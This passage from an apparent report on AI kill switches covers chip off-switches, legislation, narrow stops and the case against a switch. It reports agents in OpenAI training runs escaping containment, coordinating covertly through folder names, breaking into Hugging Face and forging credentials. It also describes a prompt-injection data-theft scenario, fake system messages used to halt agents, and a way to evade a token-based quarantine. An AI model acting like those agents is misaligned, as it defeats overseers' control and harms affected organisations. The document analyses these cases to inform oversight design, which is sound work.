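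The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless it installed a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. This is another dead-man's switch, though a very slow one unless the authorities shorten the interval. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The designers gave this circuit no remote trigger so that nobody could use it to destroy chips from a distance.

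| Proposal | Where the check takes place | What it is meant to withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | The chip's existing processors | Theft and smuggling by people who cannot attack the hardware of thousands of chips |
| CNAS operating licence | A hardened module on the chip | At first, mostly cooperative owners; with stronger hardware, owners who cheat secretly, and eventually those who do so openly |
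| FlexHEG | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure | Eventually, tampering by governments; early versions may be weaker |
| Embedded off-switch | Thousands of blocks across the chip | A secret billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 or more chips; ideally also a government that attacks them openly |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the last two. The enclosure is easier to protect physically, but it is a single point of failure. The embedded blocks avoid this weakness, but they are spread across the chip with no sealed boundary around them. Ansari argues that no government should expect unbreakable hardware. A more realistic standard is hardware that shows signs of tampering, backed by inspections, as with nuclear material.

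All these schemes need a way to check who has each chip, because the authoriser has to know whom it is licensing. A company could secretly sell some of its chips and keep requesting licences for them as if they were still in its building. Petrie's firmware paper proposes random inspections, after which the regulator would stop licensing any missing chips. CNAS also calls for a way to track who owns each chip. An off-switch that doesn't track a chip's location therefore works only as long as the records of who has the chip are accurate.

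### What exists in late 2026

Some of the technology needed to build an off-switch into a chip is already on sale. Ansari notes that the H100 has signed firmware and a way to prove its configuration to an outsider. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Researchers at RAND likened that product to their own scheme, in which a chip without a licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

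The complete switch is much less advanced. In April 2026 Ansari put embedded off-switches and FlexHEG in a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had thought, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that researchers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

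Since then, most of the public progress has been in code and simulation. Forzani implemented the "off" command in circuit-description code, which engineers use to specify a chip, for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. Petrie and Peter Drotos have published a code repository for the security blocks, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) cites it.

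Ma, Forzani and their colleagues at Princeton object that shutting down a whole chip also stops any harmless work on it. They tested ways to slow an AI by degrees on a simulated Nvidia A100, an older accelerator. Making the chip's main shared cache respond eight times more slowly cut the speed at which a language model writes its answer by about 80%, but hardly affected how fast it reads the question. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size cut the reading speed by a similar amount. The extra circuitry would be negligible. An AI slowed by 80% takes five hours to do an hour's work, which gives investigators time. But it can still do the harm eventually, so slowing it down is no substitute for a hard stop.

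Even a finished design would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of the flexHEG report, estimate that it would take one to four years to add new hardware to the leading accelerators, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for developing the most advanced AI. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the changeover would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. The older chips could still run trained models after that.

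### Nvidia's objection

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. The regulator said American experts had revealed that the company's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in a blog post that August (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025).

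NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that the company's chips have no kill switches and argues that they never should. It says a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who found a way to operate it could disable the chips. It also lists uses of GPUs, including hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. Its main historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted messages but gave the American government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. The post compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA prefers optional software that the customer controls.

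The Clipper comparison only partly fits these proposals. Petrie's blocks can stop a chip, but their design is public and is supposed to prevent them from reading or leaking the chip's data. CNAS also rejects secret monitoring and back doors. It would put licences mainly on data-centre chips, so most hospital scanners would keep working. A hospital could still lose an AI service that it relied on if the service ran in a data centre.

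Nvidia's warning about single points of failure is more convincing. Thousands of blocks make it hard to run a chip without permission, but they all depend on the same source of permission. An attacker who disabled the authoriser for longer than the licences last would stop every chip in the scheme. If somebody destroyed all copies of the private keys, the chips would never work again. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions, and shared control of the keys.

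Shared control works like voting among a plant's transmitters. Suppose five organisations each hold a key and any three can sign a licence. If each has a 1% chance of having its key stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least three keys is about 1 in 100,000. If each organisation also has a 1% chance of being unavailable, the chance that too few are left to sign is equally small. Requiring all five signatures would make forgery almost impossible, but there would be a 5% chance that a missing organisation stopped anyone from getting a licence. As with transmitters, these figures are too optimistic if all five organisations share a weakness, such as the same model of key-storage device.

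Audits are a good answer to the fear that the switch does more than its designers admit. Petrie proposes that independent experts check the final design, then take apart a sample of finished chips and photograph the circuits to look for unauthorised changes. Petrie and Aarne want the flexHEG design to be open source, so that rival governments could each check it for back doors. This would be harder to do with a commercial accelerator, whose design the manufacturer keeps confidential.

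Neither reply addresses the parking-brake comparison, which is quite accurate. The proposal's supporters want somebody other than the owner to be able to stop the chip, because the chip may be stolen or its owner may have lost control of an AI. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many governments would refuse to depend on chips that another country could switch off. China's complaint about the H20 suggests that customers can lose trust in a manufacturer even when they only suspect a switch.

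### Chip-security legislation

No American law requires an off-switch in AI chips. The bill that comes closest, the Chip Security Act, is about locating chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for it and related bills in early December. The negotiated defence bill, released on 8 December, includes it. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text was to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and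 then to both chambers for a final vote. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Congress was expected to pass the defence bill within days.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the committee approved in March, as quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism is meant to let officials tell whether somebody has illegally diverted the chips, and it can be software, hardware or a periodic inspection. Rehman objects that the inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

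The strictest option is for the chip to answer signals from trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster had nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

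A location check could become an off-switch if chips also had to stop working when their location could not be verified. Ansari describes a proposal for this called region locking. The March text provides only for a way to detect diverted chips, so officials might learn that a chip was in the wrong country but have no way to turn it off.

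## The case for stopping only the offending software and its access

An expired licence or an open breaker stops everything on the affected chip or circuit. In most AI incidents, the rightful owner has the chips and nearly all the software on them is harmless. The trouble comes from a single agent, account or model, and supporters of the third position would stop only that. A broader stop can also cause harm. *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, from the financial technology publication A-Team Insight, points out that shutting down a data centre could also interrupt the trading, settlement and risk systems that share it.

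People are also more likely to use a narrow stop than a full shutdown. Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of RAND, who thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Vermeer adds that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because they would lose money and fall behind competitors.

The wider the stop, the more certain a company needs to be that an alarm is real. Suppose, as an invented example, that an alarm warns that an agent will do $100,000 of damage unless somebody stops it. Suspending that agent costs $500 in lost work, suspending all the company's agents costs $50,000, and shutting down the data centre costs its customers $5 million. A stop is worth making if its cost is less than the damage multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real. The company should suspend the agent if that chance is above 0.5%, but suspend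 all its agents only if it is above 50%. Shutting down the data centre would never be worthwhile, because it would cost more than the damage. The argument for narrow stops is weaker for catastrophes. If the possible damage were $100 million, shutting down the data centre would be justified at a chance above 5%.

A narrow stop also requires a way to tell the target from everything else. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order led to a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The blogger adakonig writes in *The Wrong Lever* that both models were unavailable until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

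### Levels, owners and actions

In November 2026, Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown's CSET set out a way to choose where to intervene. They divide the technology an AI depends on into levels, from chips and buildings to the software and network connections it acts through. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation technically able to carry out a stop there, which may not be the AI's developer. At every level, the owner can act narrowly or broadly.

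The table applies this scheme to an agent that a company runs on a developer's commercial model. The network and hardware examples come from Feldgoise and colleagues, and the others are illustrations.

| Level | Usual owner | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Company using it | End one session | Suspend every agent |
| Credentials | Company using it, cloud provider | Revoke one agent's access | Revoke everybody's access |
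| Model | Developer, cloud provider | Block one customer | Withdraw the model from all customers |
| Network | Network operator | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses |
| Hardware | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole site |

The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block the criminal's internet address or account. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader stops at once, and their owners would have to coordinate. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest answering four questions before anyone gives an order:

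- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will halt it?
- Who owns the means of doing this, and how can they be contacted?
- How will anyone check that it has worked?

### What each stop leaves running

A hypothetical insurer uses 40 agents to handle claims. Each agent is a program that repeatedly sends the model a record of the work so far, receives the next action and carries it out in the insurer's systems. The model runs on its developer's servers. One agent opens a claim form containing hidden instructions, a trick called prompt injection, and starts copying customers' medical records to an outside server. It has also queued 200 export jobs for another program to carry out.

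The insurer can end the agent's session, which stops the agent from taking further actions, but the 200 export jobs will still run unless somebody freezes the queue. If the insurer's software automatically restarts agents that stop unexpectedly, a new session may open the same form and begin again.

Revoking the agent's credentials cuts off its access to the records, but not always immediately. An agent usually proves its identity with a token, a short signed message that names the agent and expires after a set time. Once an administrator disables that identity, the agent can't get new tokens. But many services check only the signature and the expiry time, so a token with 50 minutes left may keep working for 50 minutes. To prevent this, the database could check every request against a list of blocked identities. The insurer could also change the key that signs the tokens, but this would lock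 out the other 39 agents until they received new ones. Even then, the agent keeps running, and it may have found other passwords that still work.

The developer can disable the model's interface, for this insurer or for every customer. The loop's next request then returns an error instead of an action. Actions already under way continue, as A-Team Insight notes. If the insurer has set its software to switch to another developer's model during an outage, the loop also carries on, with a new model and the same hidden instructions.

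Disabling the interface leaves the model loaded on the developer's servers. A scheduler keeps a set number of copies running there and replaces any that stop, so shutting them down one by one doesn't work. The developer has to set that number to zero ("scale to zero"), which makes the scheduler close every copy. This stops the model for all the customers those servers supply, but servers in another region may have their own scheduler and take over the work. The weights remain in storage and the accelerators still have power, so anybody with access to the scheduler can restart the model.

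Blocking the network route to the outside server ends the leak, so the insurer should probably do this first. A firewall can block the route by discarding everything addressed to that server. Some firewalls apply new rules only to new connections, so with these an administrator also has to close the connection already open. The agent can still work inside the insurer's network and try other outside addresses. Unplugging the network cable would stop it from reaching any of them. This would be a hard stop, though only for communication.

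The insurer would have to block the route, freeze the queue, revoke the credentials and then pause the agent's program, because none of these measures is enough by itself. Pausing the program is better than deleting it because investigators can still examine its memory.

### OpenAI's two attempts in July 2026

OpenAI has used narrow stops successfully. In July 2026 it reported that an internal model built to work by itself for long periods had behaved in unwanted ways during a limited trial. The company paused access to that model, wrote new tests based on the behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring.

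The agents that broke into Hugging Face were harder to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training runs in May and June used an internal software server as a message board and a route to the internet. When agent activity crashed the server on 4 July, the security team removed exposed credentials, blocked a known way of gaining extra privileges and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, agents in these tests had regained internet access through the rebuilt server and were leaving each other messages in its folder names. They broke into Hugging Face over the following days. On 13 July they obtained the server's signing key and forged administrator credentials, so revoking their existing credentials would no longer have been enough.

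The first attempt failed largely because the people in charge did not know what they were stopping, and so had the wrong answer to CSET's first question. Another team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know that. They dealt with a compromised server and then let agents use the rebuilt version of the same service.

The second attempt was much broader. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs, and it later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused its leading models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume.

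OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also building graded responses to misbehaviour and eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, its monitors page staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. In a chemical plant, the current arrangement would count as an alarm that an operator responds to, while the automatic shutdown OpenAI wants would be closer to a trip. OpenAI has tested its monitors on records of the July incident, but neither of its August posts reports a test of an automatic shutdown.

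### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

Salesforce's MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. MuleSoft says that on most platforms, the only way to stop a rogue agent is to shut down the whole environment it runs in, which takes several minutes and stops the healthy agents too. Agent Kill Switch can stop a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a customer's entire account. An operator can reverse the stop with one command. MuleSoft argues that it is therefore rational to stop an agent on suspicion, because a mistake causes only seconds of downtime.

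MuleSoft's product documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a way to block individual agents at the model proxies, the servers that pass requests from a company's agents to the models. Each request carries a token identifying the agent. One component flags suspicious behaviour, such as a leak of personal data. A person reviews the flag and decides whether to quarantine the agent, since nothing is quarantined automatically. The proxies then compare the identity in each request with a list of blocked agents and refuse any exact match.

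According to Axios, the company says that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". MuleSoft's announcement and documentation describe no test of this claim against an agent trying to escape. The announcement also says that a quarantine applies at every proxy at once, but the documentation limits it to proxies where the customer has installed the policy. The quarantine would not affect an agent that reached a model by another route.

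Detection and blocking depend on the same token, so they can fail together, which engineers would call a common-cause failure. If a rogue agent used another agent's token, the operator would see the other agent's name and quarantine that agent instead. The rogue agent could then go back to using its own token.

MuleSoft calls its immediate cut-off a "Hard Stop". *AI Kill Switch* (2026), a guide for companies that run models, uses "Global Hard Stop" for a command that halts all of a model's work. Both depend on software, so neither is a hard stop in the industrial sense.

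### Telling an agent to stop

All these stops need cooperation from whoever controls the agent, its model or its network. If an unknown agent attacks a hospital's website, the hospital may control only the website. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tested whether text on a web page could make such an agent stop. Its benchmark, KillBench, first appeared in November 2025, and the benchmark's latest version covers newer models.

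The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful prompts, such as requests to collect personal data or find weaknesses in a website. The prompts used ten known methods of getting round a model's refusals. The second page each agent visited contained one of four texts:

- a fake system message saying that a safety check had disabled the assistant
- a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws
- a string of near-gibberish that a program had optimised to make a small model refuse
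- AutoGuard, a long notice telling the agent that it had no authorisation, which an algorithm chose from 100 candidates

The five models were GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and a version of Qwen3.5 modified to remove its safety training. The main score is the share of agents that stopped as soon as they met the text, leaving out those that had already refused the task. For example, a basic GPT-5.2 agent refused 25.1% of the prompts at the outset and stopped at the fake system message in another 72.4%. Its score was therefore 72.4 out of the remaining 74.9, or about 97%.

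The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 agents 250 harmless tasks. Without any of the texts, the agents completed 79% of them.

| Text | Average halt rate | Halt rate, safety training removed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard | 47% | 39% | 22% |
| Fake system message | 46% | 36% | 1% |
| Legal notice | 23% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Optimised string | 4% | 0% | 48% |

Success rates varied widely between models. AutoGuard stopped 83% of basic GPT-5.2 agents but only 22% of basic Gemma 4 agents. The highest rate was 98%, for Grok-4.3 agents that could process images. When the researchers told agents beforehand to ignore any such text, as an attacker could easily do, AutoGuard's average fell to 16% and the fake system message's to 8%.

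These figures also apply only if the agent reads the text, which a real agent might never do. Each result comes from a single run. Lee and colleagues present the texts as a starting point for research. They conclude that none is ready to use as a selective kill switch, because all of them disrupt legitimate agents. A website could limit this harm by placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment or account settings pages.

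Unlike a hard stop, a text of this kind works only if the agent obeys it. Even at the best result, 98%, it fails about once in 53 attempts, which in a plant would put it in SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. On average, AutoGuard fails more than half the time.

### Narrow stops first, a hard stop behind them

Every selective stop except pulling out a cable depends on working software and correct records. A company cannot revoke a password it doesn't know about or shut down a copy of a model that is missing from its inventory. A-Team Insight says that a targeted shutdown needs lists of systems, maps of their dependencies, and rehearsed procedures. Without them, a company may have to either leave a dangerous system running or disable unrelated services. The AI may also have altered the records or taken over the accounts that administrators would use to stop it.

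Supporters of selective stops answer that these should be the first layers of protection, with more drastic ones behind them. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that a serious incident may justify a broader and more disruptive stop. Colgan and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps in which disconnecting the AI from networks and revoking its passwords come well before cutting the power. The gas vessel's alarm likewise came before its trip.

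For this to work, somebody has to know quickly whether a narrow stop has failed, without relying on the AI's own logs. An operator could use instruments that the AI cannot reach to measure the network traffic leaving the building or the power the accelerators draw. If the reading did not fall within a set time, the next layer would take effect.

All the layers together have to finish before the harm is done. Copying a terabyte of weights over the 10-gigabit line in the earlier example takes about 13 minutes. If operators tried three selective stops and waited five minutes after each, the breakers would open about two minutes after the copy finished. Blocking the outside connections first would give operators more time for the other steps.

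## The case that a kill switch would do more harm than good

Supporters of selective stops still want a hard stop in reserve. Sceptics think even a reserve switch is dangerous, because people will trip it by mistake, attackers will target it and governments may find other uses for it. They would rather developers put the effort into keeping AI systems contained. The critics include security specialists, lawyers and Nvidia, which objects to switches in chips. The British government also rejected a last-resort shutdown power in September 2026, saying the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*).

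### A target for attackers

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require leading developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article in the security trade publication CyberScoop, calls this a back door, a weakness that engineers build in on purpose and somebody then has to defend. The writer concedes that the comparison with the Clipper chip has limits, since the chip put private messages at risk and a kill switch puts a service at risk. But AI agents are taking on work in banks, power grids and water systems, and an attacker who captured the switch could interrupt all of it.

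This exaggerates how much difference the law would make for software switches. Anthropic took two models offline worldwide within hours in June 2026, when no law required it to have a kill switch. An intruder with the right administrator's password could presumably have done the same. The law would add a channel for government orders, which an attacker might forge. The article also describes the Chip Security Act as mandating a kill switch in chips, but the text that the House committee approved in March would require only a way to detect diverted chips.

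New hardware would add more risk. Batteries and generators protect a data centre against sabotage of its grid supply, and a breaker downstream of them removes that protection. In April 2007, a contractor at the data centre of California's grid operator exploited this by breaking the glass over an emergency power-off button and pressing it. The electricity market's computers went down for hours, although no customers lost power. The contractor needed a pass to the building but no technical skill.

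*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists, describes a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people in charge, then attacks air traffic control and the electricity grid. It dismisses the scenario as science fiction and argues that a kill switch would not solve the problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. The lockout is a good argument against a switch that needs a password, but a weak one against a breaker, which has no password to change.

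### The June 2026 shutdown

Critics also worry about what the switch's lawful owner might do with it, and they can point to the Commerce Department's recent order to Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the order was probably an export-control letter, which takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. The government argued that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round the safeguards on one of the two models, Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the partner had found a few minor software vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other companies' public models could also find.

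The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The defence secretary, whose department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein writes that if Anthropic's account is right, the order looks like an overreaction at best and part of a vindictive campaign at worst.

Many of the people who lost access were defending computer systems. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the test behind the order. Researchers gave the models code with security flaws and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused, but when the researchers asked it to "fix this code", it did. Security teams make requests like this every day. Katie Moussouris, the independent expert Anthropic consulted, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national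 security question for the UK* (2026) describes a white paper that treats the possibility of another such withdrawal as a threat to Britain's ability to protect its networks.

Rostoum warns allied governments that Washington can now cut off their AI whenever it likes. Christakis rejects that reading in *The Anthropic episode*. The order may have been a reasonable or disproportionate response to a security concern, but Christakis does not see it as a deliberate kill switch aimed at Europe.

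The Commerce Department made two models unavailable to everyone for 18 days on disputed evidence. This supports the fear that officials would misuse a kill switch, but it doesn't show that not building one would prevent misuse, because the department needed only a letter and Anthropic's ordinary controls. Rozenshtein proposes that Congress set standards and a procedure, which would restrain officials whether or not anyone installed new hardware.

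### What real stoppages have cost

The best evidence on the cost to bystanders comes from data centres that stopped for reasons unrelated to AI.

On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery exploded during work on the uninterruptible power supply at South Korea's national data centre in Daejeon. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours. According to Red Hot Cyber (2025), 96 important systems went down and the authorities shut down hundreds more to prevent further damage. People lost access to identity card, postal, university and local government services. The national system for reporting infectious diseases also stopped.

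The precautionary part of that shutdown resembles what a kill switch would do to a shared site. Two days after the fire began, the interior ministry began restoring, one after another, 551 systems that the fire had not directly damaged (Asia Business Daily, *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*). On 9 October it raised its count of halted systems from 647 to 709, of which 27.2%, or about 193, were working again (Asia Business Daily, *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*). Even if all of those came from the undamaged group, more than 350 undamaged systems were still down after 13 days. The last of the 709 returned on 30 December, 95 days after the fire (Asia Business Daily, *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*).

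A switch would probably do less damage than this fire, because it wouldn't fill the building with smoke or burn the power and network equipment that the surviving systems depend on. The fire also destroyed a shared online drive holding 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, with no copy elsewhere. But much of the delay arose because South Korea's system for letting other sites take over was still being developed and did not fully work. A switch would expose the same weakness. In an AI shutdown, everyone else's work should ideally move to another site automatically without the AI's work moving too, which is awkward to arrange.

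British Airways lost far more from the restart of a data centre than from its shutdown. On 27 May 2017, an engineer disconnected a power supply at the site, near Heathrow, which also cut off the batteries and generators. The power came back a few minutes later in an uncontrolled way and damaged the equipment. The airline cancelled flights over three days of a holiday weekend, disrupting about 75,000 passengers. Willie Walsh, the chief executive of its parent company, put the cost at about £80 million.

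False alarms and accidents with fire-safety equipment have usually done less harm. In September 2017, maintenance work at a Microsoft data centre in northern Europe accidentally released the fire-suppression gas. The air handlers shut down as designed, some servers overheated and shut down automatically, and customers had problems for about seven hours. In February 2019, Wells Fargo's customers lost online banking and the use of some cash machines for much of a day. The bank blamed a power shutdown at one of its sites, which followed a smoke alarm after routine maintenance.

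These cases range from seven hours to 95 days. The previous section's figure of $5 million for an unnecessary shutdown may therefore be reasonable for a well-prepared site, but it is much too low for one like British Airways'.

### False trips across a fleet

If a country had 200 AI sites, and the automatic switch at each tripped falsely once a century on average, the country would have two false trips a year, even though the owner of a single site would probably never see one.

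Two false shutdowns a year, at $5 million each, would cost $10 million a year. If a real emergency occurred at one of the sites once in 50 years, the switches would cause 100 false shutdowns for every necessary one, at a total cost of $500 million. They would be worth having only if the necessary shutdown prevented more than $500 million in damage, which is plausible for a catastrophe but not for an ordinary data breach.

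A central command that stopped all 200 sites together would be worse, even if it misfired as rarely as a single site's switch, once a century. The average would still be two site shutdowns a year, but all 200 would happen on the same day, so no site could take over another's work.

Industrial plants reduce false trips by voting, which means the system shuts down only when more than one channel signals a trip. The table applies the gas plant's voting arrangements to the 200 sites, with the same yearly tests and failure rates. It assumes that 5% of failures and false signals affect all of a site's channels at once, and that technicians correct an isolated false signal before another one appears.

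| Arrangement at each site | False shutdowns in the fleet | Sites that would keep running if all 200 had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 2 a year | 1.8 on average |
| Two channels, either can trip | about 4 a year | 0.1 |
| Two channels, both must agree | about 1 in 10 years | 3.4 |
| Three channels, two must agree | about 1 in 10 years | 0.14 |

Compared with a single channel, requiring two channels to agree cuts false shutdowns to a twentieth but almost doubles the number of sites that fail to stop. With three channels, any two of which can trip the site, false shutdowns are just as rare and far fewer sites fail to stop than with a single channel. If faulty instruments were the only problem, an owner would have little reason to choose any other arrangement, since sensors and relays are cheap compared with accelerators.

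But voting protects only against errors that the channels do not share. Three monitoring programs might all mistake the same unusual but harmless job for an attack and vote to stop it.

### Limiting the damage

Most of the bystanders in these examples suffered because their services shared a building, a power supply or a network with whatever failed. An owner can avoid this by putting accelerators in separate halls with their own circuits, and keeping hospital records and payment systems elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart point out that American export controls already distinguish AI chips from others, so regulators could tell which halls qualify. The largest training sites need little separation, because they run almost nothing but AI. Separation would cost more at cloud data centres that mix accelerators with ordinary servers.

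Separate halls protect a hospital's records, but a model that reads its scans runs in the AI hall and stops with everything else there. The remedy is a fallback, like the simple controller that takes over a chemical reactor. Lieu and Moran's bill has officials consider throttling a system, restricting what it can do, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version before they order a full shutdown. An earlier version is a good fallback if the fault is in the new model, but a bad one if an attacker has taken over the servers that run both. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to have their own shutdown plan.

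Requiring two people to activate the switch would have prevented the contractor in California from shutting down the computers alone. Factory machines follow a different rule, that one action by one person must be enough, because needlessly stopping a lathe harms almost nobody. But requiring a second person also makes the switch more likely to fail in an emergency. If each authorised person has a 95% chance of being reachable and willing in time, a switch that needs one particular person fails in one emergency out of 20, and a switch that needs two particular people fails in about one out of ten. Letting any two of three people activate it reduces this to about one in 140, provided that they don't miss the call for the same reason. The fire service would still need a button that one person can press, so that button would need a guard or a camera.

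If a training job saves a checkpoint, or copy of the unfinished model, every half hour, an abrupt stop destroys at most half an hour of work. With 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, that is a loss of up to $100,000. If the site then takes 12 hours to restart, the idle accelerators cost another $2.4 million. The owner could therefore save far more money through a faster restart than through more frequent checkpoints.

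A good restart brings back the cooling first, then the network and storage, and then the accelerators one block at a time so that the returning load doesn't overwhelm the electrical equipment. Software usually causes the difficulty. For example, a storage system may need the login server before it can start, while the login server's files are on that storage system, and nobody notices the loop until everything is off at once.

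Facebook faced this sort of problem in October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command disconnected all its data centres from each other and from the internet for about six hours. Its engineers knew that restoring all the traffic suddenly could cause an electrical surge of tens of megawatts, so they increased the load gradually. The company said it was helped by drills in which it takes whole data centres offline. It had never rehearsed losing all of them together, and its own security measures slowed the engineers sent to repair the fault on site. Even so, Facebook recovered within hours from a much wider stoppage than the one that disrupted British Airways for three days.

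With all these measures, a needless stop might cost a well-run AI site a few million dollars and halt its operation for half a day. The AI's customers would still lose their service unless they had kept a fallback. The CyberScoop article warns that foreign governments may refuse to run American AI agents if the agents' makers have to keep a remote switch, and rehearsals would not reassure those governments.

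### Containment and complacency

Some sceptics would call a kill switch a distraction even if it were cheap and safe. Among those Hall interviewed, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute thinks it is reductive to speak of a single switch for such a complicated web of technologies. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to think of "an ecosystem of actions" that isolate a system or let it degrade safely, and says these will fail unless companies have decided beforehand how to respond. Both want better monitoring. The CyberScoop writer wants Congress to require red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as well as stronger security and clear liability rules.

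The break-in at Hugging Face supports the case against a kill switch. OpenAI's agents got out through a software server that should have given them no route to the internet. A kill switch could have shortened the attack, but tighter limits on what the agents could reach might have prevented it. Such limits include blocking every tool and connection that a task does not need, and issuing passwords that expire quickly.

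A kill switch and containment can be compared by how much harm each prevents. Suppose agents escape ten times and every escape does equal harm. A switch that stops two of the ten before they do harm reduces the total by 20%, while containment that prevents three of the escapes reduces it by 30%. A developer with money for only one should choose containment. Using both reduces the harm by 44%, because the switch also stops, on average, a fifth of the seven escapes that containment misses. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on the two competing for the same money and staff. Breakers and wiring come out of a different budget from software security, though the experts who would watch for escapes and decide when to shut down are scarce.

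Another worry is that people who have a switch will take less care, and industry offers evidence on both sides. At Buncefield, supervisors relied on alarms and used tanks whose automatic cut-off was missing or out of order. American nuclear operators, however, improved the way they ran their plants even though they had an emergency shutdown throughout. A typical reactor tripped unexpectedly several times a year in the early 1980s, but less than once a year on average by the 2000s.

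A probable reason is that an unplanned reactor trip is public and costs the owner days of electricity sales. Since the failures at Salem, the regulator has also required a review after each trip. At Buncefield, a sticking gauge cost the depot almost nothing until the night of the explosion. An AI developer that can reverse a stop in seconds and need not report it is more like the depot than the reactor owner.

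## Whether the danger can be recognised in time

The gas vessel trips at 50 bar and the overfed reactor at 95ºC. Engineers set these limits when they designed the plant, so nobody has to decide during an emergency whether a reading is dangerous. AI developers have not agreed on any reading that should trigger a shutdown. The automatic kill switch that Rosenfeld and others want would need either such a reading or monitoring software that can recognise the danger without one.

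Since the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI has been drawing up a list of behaviours that should set off a response, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. These behaviours are events rather than measurable quantities, so a person or a program has to interpret what an agent is doing to detect one.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

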